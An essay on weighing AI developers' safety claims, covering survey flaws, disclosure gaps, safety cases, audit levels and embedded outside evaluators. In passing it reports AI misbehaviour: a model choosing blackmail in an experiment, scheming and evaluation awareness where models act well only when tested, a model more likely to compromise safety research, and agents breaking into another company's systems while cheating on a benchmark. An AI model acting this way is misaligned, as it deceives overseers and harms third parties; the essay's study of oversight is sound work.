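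Developers accept the principle, at least in general terms. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company advised other developers to decide what to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and publish the uncertainty in the scores. Anthropic also criticised counting refusals, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well while failing people in a crisis. Business Standard adds that the company wanted tests to follow whole conversations, because a single question may not reveal how a model behaves in real use.

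### Six questions about a safety claim

A reader who wants to judge a report on its evidence can ask six questions:

1. What exactly does the developer claim?
2. Which test is supposed to support the claim?
3. What result would count as dangerous?
4. How hard did the testers try to draw out the model's full ability?
5. How does the developer get from the result to "safe"?
6. What result would have changed the decision?

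In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. It argued mainly from AI research, the field it understands best, which it treats as an early sign of what will happen in other fields. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it, since the risk claim covered every field.

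Opus 4.6 had scored so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer show what it was unable to do, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1%.

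METR also doubted that the employees could estimate what the model would do with better tools, especially if they had spent little time with it. METR's experiments on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about how AI affects their work.

Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four employees misread the question, and two answer too high and two too low. If the company talks only to those who answered too high, it corrects their mistakes and leaves the two errors that make the model look safer. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that no participant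 believed the model met the threshold.

The survey result also did not fully support the conclusion that the model was safe. Anthropic argued that the model could not fully automate AI research. But if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously, and METR thought this could bring some of the same dangers.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but largely for reasons from outside the report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of research. From the report alone, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Readers who follow this procedure therefore need to judge a claim separately from the support for it, because a badly supported claim may still be true.

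A judgment about how risky a model is can differ from a judgment about whether it has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

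### Where published reports fall short

Developers often leave the sixth question unanswered. When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, it wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. On three of the four tests it reported, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain what further result would have led it to conclude that o3 could give novices that help. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also did not make clear that spring how strong results on biology tests fitted with their conclusions. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three companies' main reports gave concrete conditions under which the company would have reached a different verdict.

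The STREAM comparison also shows how a missing detail can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both got 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but it had used an easier format in which the model picks one answer. When the test's makers later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

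Across the three reports, at least one company partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and none met the other seven. Individual tests did worse than that total suggests:

| Model | Criteria at least partly met on its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Two analysts usually graded each test separately, then settled their differences with the help of a third. The companies could object before publication. The grades measure only disclosure, so a company could meet every criterion and still have a dangerous model.

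Disclosure matters most for the fourth question, because the effort put into a test can greatly change its result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, allowing the model one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current methods cannot solve this problem. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may only have needed better instructions or tools. Tests can therefore set only a lower bound on ability, whereas a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper bound. Read strictly, their argument would leave every such claim unsupported. METR's reasoning about Opus 4.6 suggests a less strict reading, in which months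 of use by people with strong incentives to get the most out of a model make up for some of what the tests miss.

Readers also need to know which version of the model was tested. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared four older models on chemistry knowledge and on willingness to answer dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the knowledge questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Readers need both results, because the knowledge scores alone would make the two models look equally risky, and o1's refusals alone would not show what someone could get from it by breaking its safeguards.

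In *From Claims to Compliance*, the broadest count, Mahule graded 412 claims from 92 documents on a three-point scale, according to how well the documents supported them. The documents were 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on language models. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported. Safety claims did worst: 26.3% were well supported, 28.1% were unsubstantiated and 45.6% were in between. Mahule gives the overall figure an uncertainty range of 33.5% to 42.8%, about what one would get by treating all 412 claims as independent. But an author careless about one claim in a document is probably careless about the next, so the real uncertainty is likely to be larger. Developers of every size post cards on Hugging Face, so the count is a poor guide to the leading companies.

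A company can also publish a result in full and still give the wrong impression of it. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders could not reproduce several of the best scores, because these depended on internal tools, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers cannot use. The card also included a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. Protection against malicious instructions hidden in a prompt had weakened, as had the handling of self-harm. The researchers complained that Anthropic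 put these results beneath a reassuring headline.

This criticism of the headline is fair, but "seven times" also needs context. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 5% to 35% are both sevenfold, but they warrant very different levels of concern. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, and judged Anthropic more open than its rivals about test questions that had leaked into training data.

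Some of the people who build safety tests are sceptical of them too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One could not see what a good or bad score meant, beyond letting a company say that its product was okay. Those working in industry relied on internal testing and user feedback to make decisions. The five mostly worked on matters such as bias and mental health and do not represent developers who test for weapons risks, but their habits suggest that companies may not rely on published scores for their own decisions.

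### Alarming results have to pass the same test

A reader who sets motives aside has to judge evidence that a model is dangerous as strictly as evidence that it is safe. In July 2025, AISI criticised research on *scheming*, which is when a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports AISI's view that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led researchers to exaggerate their findings. AISI compared the tests to 1970s studies in which researchers, excited by the prospect of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' signing.

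Anthropic's blackmail experiment is vulnerable to this criticism. The researchers set out to make the model blackmail someone and tried repeatedly, closing off its other options as they went. The result supports the claim that the model can choose blackmail under those conditions, but it is very weak evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary use. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said he wanted to educate people with a demonstration that was "as shockingly harmful as possible". Sacks took AISI's criticism to show that the method was "effectively designed to grab headlines". Lynch's openness about wanting attention gives Sacks some support, but it doesn't affect whether the experiment had adequate controls, which is what AISI was asking.

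Weak evidence of danger can still justify precautions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, concluded that companies' published tests do not strongly show that language models could help amateurs develop biological weapons, partly because the tests arguably leave out important physical obstacles. But the tests did make such help plausible, and Epoch thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating stricter safeguards. If a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as a precaution that prevents it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the disaster's probability is above 0.1%. A test result can easily be too weak to prove danger and still leave the probability above 0.1%.

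### Taking DeepMind's safety case apart

Google DeepMind gave critics an unusually clear argument to examine when it published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one was meant to show that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that to do this, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, and used tests to argue that Gemini lacked these abilities.

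*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months, with six reviewers each working roughly a day a week for three months. They first read the safety case separately to avoid adopting one another's objections. They then checked its logic, drew up their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three arguments against DeepMind's case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents.

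The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case lacked much basic information. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They did not know whether "the model" included its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also had no hazard analysis and no statement of how confident DeepMind was.

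The reviewers weighed the test results by their likelihood ratios, which they described in words because numerical estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found "moderate" support for the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that matters for safety, which is that the model lacked them in real use.

They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a single faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike got past ordinary controls and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. Their other main example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss was less than half their own threshold for severe harm.

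Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a real deployment decision, which may be harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. They praised its clarity and thought its gaps reflected the state of the field. A vaguer safety case would have given them much less to criticise, so the number of objections is a poor measure of how bad a company's evidence is.

Overlap between tests is a problem for other safety arguments too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. The report supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose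 each line of evidence is three times as likely if the models are sound as if they are misaligned. If all four lines are independent, the combined evidence is 81 times as likely, and a reader who began with a 50% probability of hidden misalignment ends at about 1%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that misalignment would show up in the model's behaviour, the combined ratio could be as low as 3, which would leave the probability at 25%.

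### When a model recognises the test

A good score is weaker evidence if a model can tell it is being tested, because a badly behaved model might act well only when it recognises a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. The company calls this *evaluation awareness* and thinks it may be more common than researchers believe.

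In the earlier example, a safe model passes the strict tests 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. Suppose an unsafe model passes as often as a safe one whenever it recognises a test. For a reader who starts out thinking the model is 50% likely to be safe, the table shows how quickly a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety as the unsafe model recognises more of the tests.

| Share of tests an unsafe model recognises | Its chance of passing | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Reader's confidence that the model is safe |
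|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| 20% | 27% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 50% | 53% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 80% | 78% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 100% | 95% | 1.0 | 50% |

Running more tests may not help. If there is a 50% chance that an unsafe model recognises every test of a certain kind, and a 50% chance that it recognises none, then one pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of safety, and ten passes have a ratio of 2. More passes can't raise it above 2, because a model that recognises every test gets the same results as a safe one.

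Evaluation awareness is a much better reason to discount reassuring results than alarming ones, because failures keep much more of their value as evidence than passes do. If an unsafe model recognises half the tests, it still fails about 48% of the time, compared with 5% for a safe model, so the unsafe model is 9.5 times as likely to fail.

Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on transcripts of real work inside the company. It admits that its measurements of evaluation awareness are imperfect, and it plans to keep other arguments for safety alongside the tests. A reader must rely on those measurements to put a number in the first column of the table, and outsiders can do little to check them.

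### Reports written with the help of AI

Anthropic's August risk report contains a two-page section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Asking a model to criticise a report on its own risks may well turn up errors. But the model's approval is weak evidence of safety, because a misaligned model would have at least as much reason to approve as an aligned one. Its objections are more useful, since people can check them.

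A greater worry is that companies may hand over much of the writing and analysis to AI models. The danger could be worst when models are only just good enough. Staff will not rely on a model that is obviously bad at the work, and could safely rely on one that is very good at it. A model between these two levels may write a convincing explanation of why a result indicates safety even though its reasoning is wrong. Readers who judge reports on their arguments are especially likely to be misled, because they look for a plausible step from score to conclusion.

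AI could also improve the reports by repeating an experiment many times or reading far more transcripts than a safety team has time for. Readers could better judge its overall effect if companies said which parts of the analysis a model did and how people checked them.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

The six questions are of little use when a developer withholds the evidence. Reed and colleagues suggest several reasons why companies might withhold it. Sample questions from a weapons test could help an attacker. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well because they have seen the answers. And the techniques for getting the best performance from a model can be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues think companies could often publish one sample question with the dangerous details removed, and show the rest to an outside body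 that would vouch for it.

Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In November 2026, the company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), called the material commercially sensitive and said that publishing it could give rivals "a roadmap". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

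Both reasons are plausible, and both would lead to the same redactions. A company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reasons. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are. But they still have to trust METR's reading of the hidden material, which METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

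METR also has to trust Anthropic for some things. When it reviewed the February staff survey, it saw only summaries of the company's conversations with the five employees who had given worrying answers. Jurkovic and colleagues likewise had only Anthropic's report to work from. Such reviewers can find mistakes in what the company shows them but are less likely to find something it has left out.

A reader cannot completely ignore the developer's candour. A reported pass is much weaker evidence if the company might have hidden a failure, and studying the test more closely will not show how likely that is. The reader's opinion of the company therefore affects their conclusion, whether or not they state that opinion.

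Even where the scores are public, interpreting them can involve guessing a company's intentions. Mowshowitz noticed that Model 2, the unreleased model in Anthropic's August report, was only 1.5 points ahead on an index of general capability, or about a month's progress. Yet it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal work and had not bothered to give it many general skills, so the index understated its ability. That reading is sensible, but it depends on an assumption about Anthropic's purposes.

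Engineers in older industries would also object to judging a product by its test results alone. Barrett and colleagues point out that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices require evidence about how an organisation works as well as tests of its products. By that standard, a company's conduct is part of the evidence for its safety claims.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that the Astra system card, whose lead writer was Robinson, had already made this plain to an attentive reader. Robinson wanted people to look beyond rules and laws to the companies' culture, which he, unlike his readers, had seen from the inside.

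## The case for trusting only outside verification

Few readers will ever see a developer from the inside, as Robinson did, so some give a developer's account of its own model little weight until someone with access to the evidence and no stake in the verdict has checked it.

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, because the practice has a poor record in other industries. At Boeing, excessive self-certification of the 737 MAX let commercial pressure override safety, with disastrous results.

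Outside auditors would still be needed if developers published more, because some evidence has to stay confidential and some means little to non-specialists. An auditor can agree to keep this evidence confidential, study it, and tell the public what it shows. Audits could also help careful companies compete by letting customers distinguish them from companies that only claim to be careful.

The argument is more convincing for reassuring claims than for admissions of fault. Readers could believe Anthropic's admission of an eleven-month gap in its filters without an auditor, but an auditor could have helped find out whether there were other gaps that Anthropic had not mentioned.

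### How much a check is worth

In the earlier example of strict tests and a company that hides half its failures, a reader who began at 50% came away from a reassuring report only 64% confident that the model was safe. An auditor who might expose a hidden failure makes the same report more informative:

| Chance that the auditor exposes a hidden failure | Likelihood ratio of a reassuring report | Reader's confidence that the model is safe |
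|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 32% | 2.4 | 70% |
| 64% | 3.7 | 79% |
| 90% | 6.6 | 87% |
| 100% | 9.5 | 90% |

If an auditor has an 80% chance of seeing the relevant evidence, an 80% chance of recognising what it means, and a 50% chance of being allowed to publish it, the chance of exposing the failure is 32%. If the auditor were always free to publish, that chance would double to 64%, and the reader's confidence would rise from 70% to 79%. The publication terms in an auditor's contract can therefore matter as much as the auditor's skill.

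An auditor who only confirms that the company ran its tests and reported them honestly doesn't make weak tests any stronger. With the weak tests from the same example, the reader's confidence would rise no higher than 61%, even if everyone were honest.

### Four levels of assurance

Because audits vary so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Readers could tell from the level how much the auditor had examined rather than taken on trust.

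| Level | What the auditor would see | What a clean result would let a reader believe | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Versions of one system, mainly by sending them queries, and a few internal documents, typically over several weeks | Standard tests found no glaring problem with this system | Practice may differ from the paperwork, and a more skilful tester might get more out of the model |
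| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some of the systems' inner workings, test logs, records of decisions and staff from several departments, over months | The company followed its procedures in the areas sampled and did not cherry-pick its results there | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | All models and any process or decision, over several years, including internal messages about safety | Serious misstatements and large undisclosed training runs are unlikely | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
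| AAL-4 (very high) | Hardware, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams checking continuously | The claims hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that the designers of the checks did not know about |

A clean AAL-1 result would do little to reassure readers who mainly worry about concealment, because auditors at this level accept most of what the company tells them. AAL-2 is the first level that deals with *selective disclosure*, which means publishing some true results and withholding others. At that level, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined was the one in use.

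AAL-4's standard comes from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think governments may eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

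They also want auditors to assess whole companies, since an auditor can be right about a company's best-known model and miss a riskier one that only its staff use. An audit of Anthropic's public products in August 2026, for example, would have missed Model 2. Conclusions also go out of date. A company might loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the auditors leave, so auditors should state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions change.

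### Tests and reviews by invitation

Until recently, outside evaluators worked mostly through informal arrangements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as pilots, with the companies providing some non-public access and free computing credits. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, the evaluators, then part of an organisation called ARC, still needed to test the final version and train it further themselves before they could reliably judge its riskier abilities.

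Access has improved since then. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. For the next report, METR had five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

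Government bodies also test models before release, mainly AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Their tests have found problems that developers then fixed. But in December 2025 most evaluators had only the same access as an ordinary user, and those with greater access usually worked under confidential contracts.

A *compliance review* checks only whether a company has followed its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A company could pass a compliance review by writing an undemanding framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. The reviews may also improve behaviour. Research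 on auditing suggests that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers.

However, the name covers very different reviews. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any launches for the result. In the most thorough version, accountants and technical experts also examine code and monitoring systems, and the company publishes a summary and delays some launches until it complies in key areas. A reader who hears only that a review took place has no reason to assume it was thorough.

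### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, including whether the company monitors every place where staff use it. It concludes that outsiders need to work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee.

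Amodei promised such *embedded evaluators* on 12 September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic was quicker to act. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

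Staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture are off limits. Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

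METR was the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. So Anthropic had kept its promise with one organisation and begun to keep it with others.

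OpenAI had already tried a more restricted arrangement. The safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI accompanied both on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

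On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the division of work:

- Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), and will separately assess its monitoring.
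- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms differ from METR's at Anthropic in ways that affect what readers will learn:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would | Approved employees; the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
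| Limits on access | Three excluded categories | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Commenting on redactions | May say whether they were justified | May explain how they affect the conclusions |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds no record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how that limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

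Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

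In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily picked credible partners. He thought the agreements might satisfy the White House accord but did not meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He is right about the pledge, because evaluators who need permission to speak to most staff and cannot read their messages do not have the access an employee normally has.

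METR's access at Anthropic looks like AAL-2 or slightly better under Brundage and colleagues' definitions. Apollo will have some of the same tools but will be able to use them on a much smaller part of the company. Neither arrangement is close to the level at which an auditor could rule out deliberate deception.

### What the public wants

Large majorities of Americans support outside checks. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Of those surveyed, 55% strongly supported making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on the most powerful systems they build, and another 34% supported it, for a total of 89%. Support for independent review of these systems before deployment was also 89%.

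Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of the respondents, 43% thought these were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% did not know enough to say.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to. People could evidently choose more than one option. Since 72% and 37% add up to 109%, at least 9% must have chosen both the experts and the companies, and the true overlap may be much larger. Wanting independent tests is therefore compatible with wanting companies to test their own models too.

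Neither poll measured how much people would believe a particular report. Respondents were choosing policies, and the questions quoted here mentioned no costs. The questions also didn't define an independent expert, and someone who supports independent review might not accept a reviewer whom the developer chose and paid. Disclosure by the companies was exactly as popular as independent review, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public thinks company results are worthless.

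Verasight came closest to a real case when it asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, Anthropic or the US government. 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. If four honest evaluators each have a 30% chance of judging a borderline model low-risk, and their judgements are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one will judge it low-risk. A company that can guess which one gets a favourable report without pressuring anyone.

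Financial ties between evaluators and developers are a more familiar problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the evaluation. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

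METR is better placed because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But no donor can give it access to a developer's models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator may fear losing future work or access even if its fee does not depend on what it finds. Financial auditing has the same problem. They argue that auditors failed catastrophically at Enron and Wirecard when most of their revenue came from a few large clients.

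Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals may lead employees to tell evaluators less. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

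Companies have reasons to limit what evaluators see. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable. Homewood and colleagues cite 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, a cloud-computing insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. In 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

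Readers could take these conflicts into account if evaluators described them, but evaluators often leave them out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Each topic got 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average score was 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid. Only three reports described the evaluators' background.

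The outside evaluators scored no better than the companies on integrity. Only three reports scored above zero, two from Google and one from Cohere, while every report from METR, Apollo and AISI scored zero. The scores measure disclosure, so a zero means that readers could not learn from the report whether the evaluator had a conflict of interest. METR and Apollo have since become much more open about their terms, at least for their work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

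### When a check reassures too much

Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, doubts that the new teams are big enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Employee-level access gives the teams as much to read as an employee has, and he expects some things to go unreviewed.

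Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Krell thinks the comparison works against the company, because bank examiners come in larger teams and have decades of established practice. They also answer to a regulator, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued more generally that auditors tend to check an organisation's systems of control instead of the quality of its work, and that organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can check. An audit may then reassure outsiders without making anyone safer. Homewood and colleagues list a false sense of security among the risks of compliance reviews. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap" because the public thinks an audit rules out fraud and the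 profession promises much less.

The earlier table suggests how much harm this could do. A reader who hears that outsiders have checked a model, and assumes they had a 90% chance of exposing a hidden failure, will be 87% confident that the model is safe. If the check was an AAL-1 audit with almost no chance of exposing such a failure, the reader should be only about 64% confident.

### How the auditors reply

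Evaluators accept many of these criticisms and have asked for terms that would address them. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms for METR largely meet these proposals. OpenAI's terms for Apollo meet the proposal on disclosing limits more fully than the one on private interviews. Apollo will list the questions it could not assess and describes its pilot as a first step towards broader access.

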